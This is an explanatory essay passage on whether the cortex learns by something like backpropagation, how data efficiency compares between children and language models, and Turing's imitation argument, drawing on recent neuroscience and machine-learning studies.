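Both slopes are negative, so both weights should rise. With a step size of 0.1, $w_1$ becomes 0.7 and $w_2$ becomes 2.05. The output rises to 1.435, and the error measure drops from 0.5 to about 0.16. The first weight changes four times as much as the second because the second weight doubles any change in the first.

To update $w_2$, the network needs the error and the activity $h$ that arrives at that connection. To update $w_1$, it also needs the value of $w_2$, including its sign, because if $w_2$ were −2, the network would have to lower $w_1$ to raise its output. A computer reads $w_2$ from memory. In a brain, $w_2$ would be the strength of a synapse on another cell further along, and signals cross that synapse away from the neuron where $w_1$ has to change. Neuroscientists call the difficulty of getting $w_2$ back to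 that neuron the weight transport problem.

The cortex has many connections that run back from higher areas to lower ones, so an error signal could return through a separate synapse of strength $b$. The update to $w_1$ would then use $b$ in place of $w_2$. With $w_2$ at 2, the update is exact if $b$ is 2, in the right direction but half as large as it should be if $b$ is 1, and in the wrong direction if $b$ is −1.

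A feedback weight with the wrong sign may not prevent learning. *The brain as a blueprint* (Etter, 2025), a survey of brain-inspired learning methods, describes feedback alignment, in which the feedback weights are random and never change, and the forward weights adapt until the feedback becomes useful. This happens in the two-weight network if $b$ stays at −1 and the steps are very small. At first $w_1$ falls when it should rise, and the output drops from 1 to about −1.7. Once $w_1$ is negative, the ordinary update for $w_2$ lowers that weight too. When $w_2$ drops below zero, $b$ has the right sign, and the weights settle near −2.43 and −0.82, whose product is the target of 2.

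Another method gives each feedback weight the same sign as the corresponding forward weight but ignores its size. Etter reports that networks trained this way have in some cases come close to backpropagation's accuracy on ImageNet. Learning therefore doesn't need an exact copy of the forward weights, so weight transport is a weaker objection than it once seemed.

These methods still assume that each forward neuron has its own partner in the feedback pathway. In *How Biological Synapses Self-Assemble Gradient Learning*, Liao, Ziyin and colleagues (2026) ask how a brain could have built such a circuit. In their model, two streams of neurons run in opposite directions, with random connections between them. Each synapse changes according to its own activity and that of other synapses on the same cell. They prove that the connections organise themselves until learning approximates a general form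 of gradient descent. The network performs competitively on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. However, the model assumes that the error at the output is already available, and it completes the forward computation before beginning the feedback.

### Timing and signs

A common objection to the idea that the brain learns by gradient descent is that cortical neurons send and receive signals in both directions all the time, so feedback about errors could interfere with their responses to the senses. An artificial network avoids this problem because it computes its output, stops, and then sends errors backwards.

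Gradient descent also uses positive and negative values in ways that neurons cannot easily match. An error can be negative, but a neuron cannot fire at a negative rate. Most neurons also either excite all the cells they contact or inhibit all of them, whereas gradient descent can change a weight from positive to negative. Both weights changed sign in the feedback alignment example, which real synapses could not do. Fixed signs do not seem to prevent learning, though. When Galloni and colleagues used backpropagation to train a network with separate excitatory and inhibitory units, it recognised handwritten digits about as well as an ordinary network.

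Francis Crick doubted in 1989 that brains could use backpropagation, and many neuroscientists have agreed with him. Researchers still consider the possibility partly because the simplest alternatives learn poorly. One of these, Hebbian learning, strengthens a synapse when the cells on both sides of it are active together. In the two-weight network, it would raise both weights whether the target was 2 or 0.5, because it doesn't use the target. Galloni and colleagues trained the inner layers of a network with a Hebbian rule and found that the network classified images badly.

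Chemicals such as dopamine carry information about success. But the brain releases them over large groups of neurons, so a cell that helped and a cell that hindered receive much the same signal. Mark Harnett, a neuroscientist at MIT, says learning this way works but is inefficient. Backpropagation gives every neuron its own correction, and theorists have proposed several ways the cortex might do the same.

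### Feedback to the upper dendrites

One group of theories relies on the shape of pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex. Neurons receive input on branches called dendrites. The dendrites near the base of a pyramidal cell mostly receive signals coming up from the senses, while a long apical dendrite stretches towards the brain's surface and mostly receives feedback from higher areas. Because the two kinds of input arrive in different places, the cell could keep corrections separate from sensory input.

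Galloni and colleagues simulate a version they call dendritic target propagation:

1. A stimulus activates the network, and the higher layers send feedback to the apical dendrites of the layer below.
2. Inhibitory neurons learn to cancel this expected feedback. If excitation contributes 5 units and inhibition removes 5, nothing remains.
3. A teaching input nudges the output neurons towards the right answer. The feedback changes but the inhibition has not adjusted to it. If excitation rises to 6, a signal of +1 remains, and if it falls to 4, the remainder is −1.
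4. The remainder determines whether the cell's incoming synapses strengthen or weaken, and by how much. It also nudges the cell's own firing, which alters the feedback to the next layer down.

The correction can be negative even though no cell fires at a negative rate. The simulated network learned to classify images, and still did so when the forward and feedback weights started out different and changed independently. But the programmers supplied the right answers, and only after the network had settled on a response, so training was still divided into phases.

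### Error neurons

Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026), in *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, doubt that dendrites alone could compute errors. They object that two earlier models in which dendrites do so need inhibitory neurons to copy the activity of pyramidal cells exactly. In their simulations, such models also failed to learn across more than two cortical areas.

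They propose that some pyramidal cells represent the world and others represent errors. Representation neurons pass their activity from area to area in one direction, and error neurons pass theirs in the other. Within each area, error neurons send corrections to the representation neurons nearby. Leaving aside a small leak of current, a representation neuron's voltage settles at a weighted average of its two kinds of input:

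$$u = \frac{g_{\text{rep}}\,u_{\text{pred}} + g_{\text{err}}\,u_{\text{err}}}{g_{\text{rep}} + g_{\text{err}}}$$

Here $u_{\text{pred}}$ is the voltage on the branch that receives signals from other representation neurons, $u_{\text{err}}$ is the voltage on the branch that receives errors, and each $g$ measures how strongly a branch affects the cell body. If the error branch has a tenth of the influence, with $u_{\text{pred}} = 1$ and $u_{\text{err}} = 2$, the cell settles at 1.1 instead of 1, and its active synapses strengthen in proportion to the difference of 0.1. As the error branch's influence shrinks towards zero, the network behaves increasingly like an artificial one trained by backpropagation. The network learns continuously, without separate phases.

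In support, Max and colleagues cite recordings from people, monkeys and mice in which cortical cells respond when a stimulus differs from the one expected. These responses show that the cortex registers errors, but not that it passes them back through a chain of areas with the right value for each cell.

### Differences over time

O'Reilly (2026), in *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, rejects the idea that separate neurons encode errors, because he thinks cortical cells are too densely interconnected to keep errors apart from other signals. In his theory, the error is the difference between a cell's activity at one moment and its activity a fraction of a second later.

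The process takes about 200 milliseconds. During the first half, the cortex predicts what is about to happen, partly through the pulvinar, a region of the thalamus deep in the brain that receives many weak inputs from higher cortical areas. Then a few very strong inputs from lower areas arrive in a burst and make the pulvinar's activity reflect what actually happened. Connections run both ways between the pulvinar and the cortex and between cortical areas, so the new activity spreads, and each cell's activity rises or falls toward what it should have been.

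Each synapse then has to detect whether activity has risen or fallen. O'Reilly suggests that it does this through two competing enzymes. One responds quickly to recent activity and strengthens the synapse, while the other responds slowly and weakens it. If activity has just jumped from 25 to 50 signals a second, the fast enzyme already reflects a rate near 50 and the slow one a rate nearer 25, so the synapse strengthens. After a drop, the slow enzyme still reflects the earlier, higher rate, so the synapse weakens. O'Reilly cites evidence that the two enzymes compete, but the difference in their speeds is a hypothesis.

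The theory depends on alternating phases, but Max and colleagues designed their model to avoid them, so the theory and the model cannot both be right about the same circuit. The simulations have weakened the objection that no biological circuit could approximate backpropagation. Experiments must determine which of these mechanisms, if any, brains use.

### Opposite signals in the dendrites of mice

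An experimenter has to know whether more activity in a given neuron would help or hurt performance to recognise a gradient in the brain, and nobody knows that for ordinary behaviour. Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) solved this problem in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* by designing a task in which they chose which neurons' activity would help and which would hurt.

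In each of six mice, the researchers chose eight or ten pyramidal neurons and divided them at random into two equal groups. A computer read the neurons' activity through a microscope and used it to rotate a striped pattern on a screen. Activity in one group turned the pattern towards a target angle, and activity in the other turned it away. A mouse that reached the target within 28 seconds received sugar water. The researchers set the difficulty so that chance activity would succeed about half the time. On average, the mice succeeded 63% of the time over the first eight days and 80% over the next six, mainly by quieting the group that turned the pattern away.

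The researchers also measured activity in each neuron's apical dendrite. A dendrite and its cell body usually brighten together, so they predicted each dendrite's brightness from its cell body's and analysed the difference between the predicted and actual values. In all six mice, dendrites in the helpful group were brighter, relative to their cell bodies, than those in the harmful group while the pattern was moving towards the target, and dimmer while it was moving away. A single signal broadcast to every cell would have affected both groups alike, whereas gradients for the two groups have opposite signs.

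The effect was small, with the two groups differing on average by about 0.15 of a standard deviation. A program using the combined dendritic signals of all the recorded neurons could tell rewarded trials from unrewarded ones 63% of the time just after the outcome and 57% of the time just before it, compared with about 50% for guessing. The differences are reliable over many sessions, but a clean readout of an error would be far more accurate.

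In other mice, the team used light to activate inhibitory cells near the brain's surface that suppress apical dendrites. The opposite signals disappeared, and so did the learning. The mice's success rate later in training was 56%, close to chance. Francioni and colleagues conclude that computation in the dendrites is necessary for learning the task. But the same treatment cut activity in the cell bodies almost fivefold. The team recalibrated the task to the quieter cells, so the mice could still succeed about half the time by chance, but cortex with so little activity might fail to learn for other reasons.

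The dendritic signals also don't quite match backpropagation, because they tracked whether the error was rising or falling, while backpropagation uses the error's current value. Francioni and colleagues say their results could equally fit target propagation, in which feedback gives each neuron an activity level to aim for. They also don't know whether the signals change synapses or only help the animal control the pattern from moment to moment. Some neighbouring neurons with no direct control over the pattern showed the same opposite signals if their activity was correlated with that of one of the groups. That could mean the signal depends on a cell's correlations as much as its contribution, unless those neighbours were influencing the chosen cells.

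These figures come from the January 2025 preprint. *Nature* published the study in its 25 February 2026 issue, according to the McGovern Institute's *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn*. Harnett, who led the work, calls it the first biological evidence of learning from neuron-specific signals in the cortex. The study is good evidence for neuron-specific corrections, which backpropagation and several other methods use.

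### Rising and falling activity at a synapse

In *Synaptic Plasticity as a Function of the Temporal Derivative* (2026), Jang, Flores, O'Reilly and colleagues tested the part of O'Reilly's theory that concerns single synapses. They kept slices of mouse hippocampus, a region important for memory, alive in a dish and stimulated cells on both sides of a synapse for 200 milliseconds. The rate in each half of that time was either 25 or 50 signals a second, which gave four patterns. After ten repetitions they checked whether the synapse had changed.

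| First 100 milliseconds | Second 100 milliseconds | Effect on the synapse |
|---|---|---|
| 25 a second | 50 a second | Stronger |
| 50 a second | 25 a second | Weaker |
| 25 a second | 25 a second | No net change |
| 50 a second | 50 a second | No net change |

The rising and falling patterns contain the same total activity, so the order of that activity must explain their different effects. The constant high rate contains the most activity, so a standard Hebbian account would predict strengthening there. O'Reilly's theory predicted all four results.

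The experimenters imposed the activity, so the synapse was not responding to a prediction or a mistake. The tissue also came from the hippocampus, while the theory is about the neocortex, the newer and much larger part of the cortex. The experiment supports a rule that would let a synapse use an error expressed as a change in activity. It does not show whether living brains produce changes that match the gradient.

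The rise and fall in this experiment also differ from those in the mouse study. Jang and colleagues varied the activity of cells, whereas Francioni and colleagues found signals that followed changes in the error of the whole task, so the results don't establish a single mechanism. No experiment has yet traced an error from a brain circuit's output back through several stages and shown that it changed the synapses at each stage as the gradient requires.

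### Learning that does not follow the gradient

Ninou, Kadmon and Cayco-Gajic (2025), in *Curl Descent*, show that a network can learn without following the gradient of any error measure. In the brain, the same local activity strengthens some synapses and weakens others. Their model builds on this variety by having some weights follow gradient descent while others change in the opposite direction.

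The two-weight network shows how this can work. With a step size of 0.1, the first weight rises from 0.5 to 0.7 as before, but the second now falls from 2 to 1.95 when it should rise. The output still improves from 1 to 1.365, because the first weight has more influence. If training continues in very small steps, the second weight keeps moving the wrong way, but the network still reaches its target output of 2, with the weights settling near 1.19 and 1.69.

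The name "curl" refers to a rotation in the way the weights move. In continuous time, with a target of $s$ and an input of 1, the weights change at the rates

$$\dot{w}_1 = w_2(s - w_1w_2), \qquad \dot{w}_2 = -w_1(s - w_1w_2)$$

If these rates followed the slope of some hidden error measure, the derivative of the first with respect to $w_2$ would equal the derivative of the second with respect to $w_1$. The derivatives are $s - 2w_1w_2$ and $-(s - 2w_1w_2)$, which have opposite signs, so no such measure exists.

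In the two-weight network, the method makes half of the possible solutions unstable, and if both weights start out small, they circle forever without reaching a solution. Ninou and colleagues found that large networks can still learn with a moderate share of their synapses reversed, depending on the network's shape, but that learning can become chaotic beyond a threshold. Some networks learned faster than with gradient descent, because a temporary increase in error freed them from places where learning had stalled. These results show that successful learning doesn't imply gradient descent, but they come from mathematics and simulation, so they don't show that brains learn this way. The model also uses ordinary backpropagated errors before it reverses some of the updates, so it still needs a solution to credit assignment.

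In 2024, Yuhang Song, Rafal Bogacz and colleagues proposed another alternative, called prospective configuration. Under this proposal, neurons first settle into the activity that learning should produce, and synapses then change to make that activity easier to repeat. In backpropagation, the weights change first and new activity follows. Song and colleagues argue that prospective configuration reproduces results from learning experiments with people and rats.

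In the two-weight network, one would hold the output at the target of 2 and let the middle unit find a compromise between the 0.5 that its input suggests and the 1 that the output needs. It minimises

$$\frac{1}{2}(h - 0.5)^2 + \frac{1}{2}(2 - 2h)^2$$

and settles at $h = 0.9$. The updates are then proportional to 0.4 for the first weight and 0.18 for the second. Both weights rise, as they do under backpropagation, but in a ratio of about 2.2 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. Whether to call that "something like gradient descent" is partly a matter of taste. Max and colleagues treat backpropagation and predictive coding, the family of models to which this example belongs, as close relatives. Hu, Glatz and Palmer (2026), in *Local processors*, present learning in dendrites as an alternative to backpropagation, though they also write that it approximates backpropagation locally.

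Geoffrey Hinton, who helped popularize backpropagation in 1986, co-wrote a 2020 review arguing that the brain might approximate it. But in 2022 he wrote that backpropagation remained implausible as a model of how the cortex learns, and proposed a method that needs no backward pass.

The brain may well use several learning rules. O'Reilly's theory describes slow changes, but he accepts that the output cells of the hippocampus learn by a much faster process, in which a surge of activity in a dendrite alters synapses that were active within the past few seconds. Dopamine has a separate role in learning. So the strong claim might be true of parts of the cortex but not of the whole brain.

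### What would follow for AGI

Even if the strong claim is true, gradient descent alone cannot guarantee general intelligence. It lowers a particular measure of error for a particular network, given particular experience. The same rule trains a small network to recognise handwritten digits and a large language model to write essays, so the rule alone cannot explain the difference in their abilities.

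The brain's network differs from artificial ones in ways that may matter. Hu and colleagues report that a single branch of a human dendrite can compute "exclusive or", responding when exactly one of two inputs is on. An ordinary artificial network needs an extra layer of units to do that. Evolution also shaped the brain's wiring before any individual began to learn.

The brain's objective is even less certain. Francioni and colleagues had to invent one because nobody knows whether brains represent an error measure explicitly. Etter suggests that the only objective in biology may be survival. O'Reilly thinks the cortex learns by predicting what will happen next, much as language models do, but that it predicts sensory input rather than text. LeCun could accept all of O'Reilly's account, since he objects to learning from text alone and not to gradient descent.

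The strong claim, if true, would be stronger evidence against the view that machine learning can never produce AGI, because it would mean that a physical system had acquired much of its general intelligence by a procedure that engineers already use. Landgrebe and Smith deny that the brain's ability to cope with new situations depends on any algorithm, so they would have to explain why learning in the cortex approximates one so well. They could still answer that a rule for changing synapses is only a partial model of the brain, and that this ability comes from elsewhere.

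This reasoning risks being circular, because part of the case for the strong claim comes from artificial intelligence. O'Reilly requires a theory of the cortex to use a learning method "known to scale to human-level intelligence", and says only backpropagation qualifies, citing the success of language models and other artificial networks. Max and colleagues also give backpropagation's success in artificial networks as a reason to look for it in the brain. That may be a sensible way to choose a hypothesis, but anyone who argues that the brain must use backpropagation because it leads to human-level intelligence cannot then cite the brain as independent proof that backpropagation leads there. The argument needs evidence from brains alone, such as the recordings from mice, and that evidence is still thin.

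Sceptics sometimes point out that backpropagation is biologically implausible, but this does not show that machines which use it must fall short. If the brain uses another rule, engineers could program that rule into a computer, as theorists in this field already do with their own proposals. The program would still be machine learning, because it would adjust its parameters in response to experience. Discovering such a rule would help a sceptic about present methods only if the rule could learn something that backpropagation cannot, or could learn the same things from much less experience.

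The difference could also be an advantage for machines. When Hinton left Google in 2023, he said that language models seemed to contain far more knowledge than any one person, with far fewer connections than a brain. He took this as a sign that backpropagation might be a better learning algorithm than the brain's own. That possibility was one of his reasons for thinking that machines could overtake people sooner than he had expected.

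## What evolution supplied and how much data people and models need

A language model may hold its knowledge in fewer connections than a brain has, but it needs far more text than a person does to acquire it. Sceptics take this lower data efficiency (how much a learner gains from a given amount of experience) as a sign that machine learning lacks something. Defenders reply that evolution has already given babies the equivalent of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

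A child has heard about 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained Llama 3, an open model from 2024, on roughly 15 trillion tokens, which is 150,000 times that number. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) makes the same comparison but mistakenly puts the gap at three to four factors of ten, when it is more than five. Alibaba trained Qwen3, an open model from 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. At three words to every four tokens, that is about 270,000 words for each one the child heard.

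The comparison is somewhat unfair to Qwen3, whose training text covered 119 languages and much law, medicine and programming. No child learns all that from 100 million words. But it also leaves out everything children take in without language.

### What a child sees

LeCun has estimated how much data reaches a four-year-old through the eyes. He assumes 16,000 waking hours and two million nerve fibres from the eyes to the brain, each carrying about one byte a second:

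$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2{,}000{,}000 \approx 1.15 \times 10^{14} \text{ bytes}$$

Thirty trillion tokens at three bytes each come to $0.9 \times 10^{14}$ bytes, so the child has received about as much data as a large language model. An earlier version of the estimate assumed ten bytes a second per fibre, which would mean the child had received far more. If LeCun is right, children learn from a richer source of data, rather than from unusually little data. He concludes that models need that source too.

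However, the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much there is to learn. A child who stares at a bedroom wall for an hour receives over seven billion bytes. LeCun considers such repetition useful, because a learner can only pick up structure that recurs.

Children born blind are harder for him to explain. They miss nearly all of this data, yet they learn to speak and reason, and many reach the top of demanding professions. In the 1980s the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied a blind girl called Kelli, who learned a meaning for "look". When they asked her to look up, she raised her hands, while sighted children in blindfolds tilted their heads back. She had apparently understood looking as a way of exploring, which she did by touch.

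LeCun could answer that Kelli still handled objects, moved around and learned what her actions caused. The evidence from blind children therefore counts against the idea that people owe their intelligence to the amount of visual data they receive, but not against his broader view that a learner needs contact with the physical world.

### Models on a child's budget of words

The fairest way to compare models with people is to give a model as many words as a child hears. BabyLM, an annual competition that began in 2023, does this by limiting entrants to 100 million words of training text, or 10 million in a smaller contest. Under the current rules, a model may go through the text about ten times (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*).

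The best-known test in the competition, BLiMP, contains 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model passes an item if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compares the strongest results. GPT-BERT won in 2024 by learning both to predict the next token and to fill in missing ones. It scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people score about 90%, and their combined judgements reach 96%.

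That gap widens with harder grammar. English speakers turn "The boy who is smiling can sing" into a question by moving "can" to the front. A learner following the simpler rule of moving the first auxiliary verb would say "Is the boy who smiling can sing?" Bazin and colleagues report that models trained on about as much data as a child receives tend towards rules based on word order, and that GPT-2, an older design, barely beats chance on forming questions. Children handle syntax much as adults do by the age of five, after exposure to about 50 million words.

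*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) gives the most recent official results, covering 32 submitted models. In the 100-million-word contest, the best new model averaged 58.4 on the language tasks, while a version of GPT-BERT that the organisers had retrained averaged 63.0. In the 10-million-word contest, the winner beat the organisers' models by one point, 58.3 to 57.3. Some small models did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, so learning basic grammar does not seem to require trillions of words. All of them scored below people on GLUE, a set of tests of language understanding.

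The organisers have scheduled the 2026 round's workshop for late October. The scores on this year's public leaderboard don't suggest a breakthrough. Among the entries that *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) compared in early May, the best English BLiMP score was 80.75%. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) lists July results for models trained on 10 million words. One of the organisers' GPT-BERT models in that list scored 71.66% on BLiMP and 49.49% on EWoK, a test of basic knowledge about the world on which guessing gets half the answers right. The 2024 competition did not limit how many times a model could be trained on the same text, which may explain part of the drop on BLiMP.

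Large models are flexible because they can often pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. Charpentier and colleagues found that models trained within BabyLM's data limit could not do this reliably. They cite earlier research in which the necessary circuits appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Even the lower figure is equivalent to about nineteen times the number of words a person encounters in childhood.

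The type of text matters little. Bazin and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words scored the same on BLiMP whether the words came from conversations with children or from Wikipedia. They suggest that children either have different built-in biases from language models or respond to things a transcript leaves out, such as who is speaking. Adding pictures has not helped either. Choshen and colleagues report that no entry in the image contest beat the organisers' own models, and *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) concludes that current designs struggle to combine vision with language learning. But captioned photographs are a poor substitute for what a child sees, so these results are weak evidence about LeCun's proposal.

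Some apparent gains in efficiency depend on data not counted in the budget. *Qwenfant* (2026) improved on its baseline by 11 points, partly by having a large language model summarise and translate the training text. That large model had been trained on vastly more text than the small one. Parents also prepare what their children hear, but they do so without having read trillions of words.

### What fits in a genome

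BabyLM therefore supports the sceptics' observation that people learn more from the same number of words. Defenders explain this by saying that a BabyLM model starts with random weights, while a baby starts with the results of hundreds of millions of years of evolution. Evolution could work as pretraining does only if babies inherit those results, which they must do mainly through the genome.

A human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes 2 bits to record:

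$$3 \times 10^9 \times 2 = 6 \times 10^9 \text{ bits} \approx 0.75 \text{ gigabytes}$$

The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses. Storing one bit for each would take 12.5 terabytes, nearly 17,000 times what the genome can hold, and much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain. The weights of a large language model would not fit in the genome either. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, which would fill more than 250 genomes at one bit each.

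The neuroscientist Anthony Zador made this argument in 2019 and called the limit a genomic bottleneck. He pointed out that even a list of the human brain's connections would be far too long for the genome to hold. Identifying one target among 86 billion neurons takes about 36 bits, so the full list would need some 450 terabytes. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, so a full list of its connections would take less than 60,000 bits, and its genome holds about 200 million. Evolution could in principle have encoded every connection in the worm's brain this way, but not every connection in the human brain.

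Evolution must have stored something more compact, such as rules for which types of cell connect to each other, drives that make some experiences rewarding, and procedures for learning. Zador still thinks most animal behaviour owes more to inherited wiring than to clever learning. Spiders, for example, hunt without lessons, and foals stand within hours of birth.

A short rule can also produce many weights if they follow a pattern. In 2024 Zador and colleagues compressed the weights of trained artificial networks by several orders of magnitude and built new networks from the compressed description. Before any training, these could perform almost as well as the originals. So evolution can pass on skills through the bottleneck, but not a large body of arbitrary detail, such as the vocabulary of English or the capitals of the world.

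Much of what a language model learns in pretraining is arbitrary detail, which a child also has to learn. Evolution can only have helped by enabling the child to learn more from each sentence, not by supplying the data in advance. The defenders' explanation of why children need less data can still hold on these terms, but a sceptic such as Marcus can then say that current models lack exactly this ability.

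### Is the cortex a general-purpose learner?

How much models lack that evolution gave people depends on how complicated the inherited learner is. Jacob Cannell, a writer on AI and neuroscience, argued in 2015 that the brain is a universal learning machine. On his view, the cortex starts out with much the same circuit everywhere, and experience gives each region its function. Evolution would then have needed to specify only a general learning procedure and some simpler circuits deeper in the brain, which takes little enough information to fit easily in a genome.

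Experiments on ferrets support him. Neuroscientists redirected signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the brain region that normally handles sound. That region developed cells that responded to lines at particular angles, as cells in visual areas do, and the animals could use it to see. In people who have been blind from birth, areas that usually process vision respond to Braille and speech.

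Critics point out that language settles in much the same places in nearly everyone, and that adults who suffer damage there often never fully recover their speech. This seems odd if any piece of cortex can learn to process language. Cannell attributes the common layout to efficient wiring, since each function has a best location given where its inputs arrive. He also thinks relearning a language should take years, as learning it did the first time, and that adults have less spare cortex than children. Children who lose the usual language areas around birth generally learn to speak using the other side of the brain, which fits his account better than one in which the location of language is strictly fixed.

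But a flexible cortex is not enough for human intelligence, because other mammals have one too. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg brought a young chimpanzee named Gua into their home and raised her with their infant son for nine months. She learned to obey many spoken requests but never learned to talk. Chimpanzees have poor control over their voices, but even those that later researchers taught to sign did not approach a child's grammar.

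Gua, a chimpanzee raised like a human child, got a child's data but had a chimpanzee's genome. Her brain would have grown to about a third the size of a human one, and that could be the main difference. If so, scaling up a general learner may be enough, as defenders of present methods hope. But the human brain may also have learning procedures that hers lacked, in which case she would not have talked even with a larger brain. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

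### Evolution as a search for ideas

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a debate with the AI researcher Abram Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues that procedures matter most. He thinks a powerful mind needs a number of algorithmic ideas, and that evolution found them through an enormous search. Evolution varied many features of the brain at once over a very long time, and tested each design by how well the mind that grew from it coped with life. He considers impressive behaviour from today's models weak evidence that engineers have found such ideas too, and counts poor data efficiency among the signs that they have not.

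Carl Shulman and Ajeya Cotra, who study the future of AI, have argued that enough computing power would eventually allow engineers to evolve an AGI by repeating evolution's search on computers. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen broadly agrees but doubts that it would happen soon. Evolution took many generations, one after another, and adding machines does little to shorten that sequence. Simplifying the simulated world could save time, but it might also remove whatever made the real search productive.

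Models might also absorb evolution's ideas from human text, which contains traces of how people think. Benson-Tilsen replies that writers record their conclusions and leave out the false starts and small mental habits that led to them. Few mathematicians have tried to describe how they think. This is a good objection to learning from text alone, but it has less force against training on tasks with checkable answers, where the model learns from its own attempts.

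Demski agrees that models need much more data than people and that AGI would probably take longer if this continued, but he doesn't think it has to. The BabyLM contest changed his mind, because entrants reached roughly the level of GPT-2 on a human-sized amount of text by adjusting the design and going over the text more often. Companies that run short of data could do the same. Benson-Tilsen answered, "so it does much worse, you're saying?" GPT-2 dates from 2019, and its abilities are clearly below a teenager's. Demski's point was about the direction of progress, but the 2025 results weaken that too, because the best new entry did only slightly better than the organisers' models in the 10-million-word contest, and none beat GPT-BERT in the 100-million-word one.

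He also argues that larger models learn more from the same data, so that some of their failings may disappear with size. The first half of this is well established. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind fitted a formula to the errors of hundreds of language models with $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens:

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

By this formula, a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens ends with an error of about 2.22. A model with 100 billion parameters would reach the same error after 35 billion tokens, which is nearly thirty times less data.

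Size cannot close the whole gap, however. If $N$ grows without limit, the middle term vanishes, but the model still needs about 20 billion tokens to reach 2.22. A child's 100 million words are about 130 million tokens, so an infinitely large model would need about 150 times as much text as a child hears to match a model that is small by today's standards. The formula describes one family of designs trained on their text once, and 130 million tokens is far below the range of the experiments. It does not limit what a better learning method could do, but it suggests that models will need such a method to become as data-efficient as people.

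Demski expects that they can. He argues that failed experiments in AI are cheap, so researchers can keep removing one weakness after another without a complete theory of intelligence. *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026) tries to imitate evolution's contribution directly. It first trains a model on what it calls structural data, then on English, Dutch and Chinese. The model scored between 72% and 78% on grammar tests, so this substitute for an inherited head start has not brought it to human level.

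Machines may not need to match people's data efficiency to match their abilities. A machine that learns inefficiently can still become excellent at a task if data are plentiful or a computer can generate more. Inefficiency matters most when data are scarce, as in a new job or a new field of research.

### Learning after training

People learn throughout their lives, while the weights of a deployed language model usually stay fixed until its developers train it again. Continual learning means acquiring new knowledge after the main training, then keeping and using it without losing earlier knowledge.

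Gradient descent makes it difficult to learn tasks one after another because the tasks share weights. Suppose a model predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and both weights start at 0. The first task is to output 2 when both inputs are 1, and gradient descent brings both weights to 1. The second task is to output 3 when the inputs are 1 and 0. Only $w_1$ affects that output, so training raises it to 3 and leaves $w_2$ at 1. The model now outputs 4 on the first task instead of 2. Weights of 3 and −1 would solve both tasks, and training on a mixture of the two would find them. But training on the second task alone doesn't correct errors on the first. Researchers call this loss of earlier learning catastrophic forgetting.

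Replaying old examples alongside new ones reduces the problem, but it takes more computation as the old material accumulates. In January 2026 Idan Shenfeld and colleagues described a method that needs less. They give one copy of a model a demonstration of a new skill, then use that copy to train another, which is not given the demonstration, on answers the second copy generates. Because the training stays close to the model's existing outputs, it disrupts fewer of its earlier abilities. In their experiments one model learned several skills in succession without getting worse at the earlier ones, while ordinary training on the same demonstrations caused much more forgetting. This is good evidence that gradient descent does not inevitably cause forgetting, but the experiments covered only a few skills, far less than a person learns over years in a job.

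Developers can also leave the weights alone and let the model consult its recent history. *DeepSeek-V4* is one of several systems designed to take in a million tokens at once, which is about 750,000 words, or what a child hears in five weeks. To keep information for longer, an assistant can write notes in files and look them up when needed. This works well for facts, but practicing a trade also changes what a person notices and what they can do without thinking.

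Benson-Tilsen wrote in 2023 that even constant retraining would fall short for this reason. In his view, people reshape their concepts to fit new situations and pick up new analogies quickly, while further training only gives a language model more fragments of understanding, each of which takes a lot of data. He did not test this. A direct test would give a model and a person the same few months in a job that nobody has written about and compare how well each did it.

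## Whether a perfect imitation of intelligence is intelligence

Suppose a model spent those few months in the unfamiliar job and did it as well as the person. Some sceptics would still say it had only imitated intelligence. The usual reply is that anything able to imitate intelligence in every situation would have to be intelligent.

People use this slogan to support three different conclusions: that the system has the capability, that it understands what it is doing, and that it is conscious, meaning that it has experiences. A chess program that perfectly imitated a grandmaster's moves would win as often as the grandmaster, so it would have the capability. It might still not understand chess as a person does, and it could presumably lose without feeling anything. The philosopher John Searle similarly observed that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet.

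A forecast of what machines will do depends only on their capabilities. If a program can do a junior lawyer's work, a firm can stop hiring junior lawyers whether or not the program understands the law. A program that breaks into a bank's computers does the same damage whether or not it is conscious. Understanding may matter indirectly if systems without it tend to fail in new situations, but those failures will show in what the systems do.

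### Turing's argument

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a game to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too vague to answer. In its first form, a man and a woman answer typed questions from a judge in another room. The man pretends to be the woman, and the judge has to work out which is which. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. In the version most researchers now use, the judge has to tell a machine from a person.

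Typing hides the machine's appearance but lets the judge ask about almost anything. Turing imagined a judge asking for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move. He considered the objection that a machine might write a good sonnet without thought or feeling. He answered that nobody has direct access to another person's mind either. We credit other people with thought because of what they say and do, so it would be inconsistent to refuse the same credit to a machine that did equally well.

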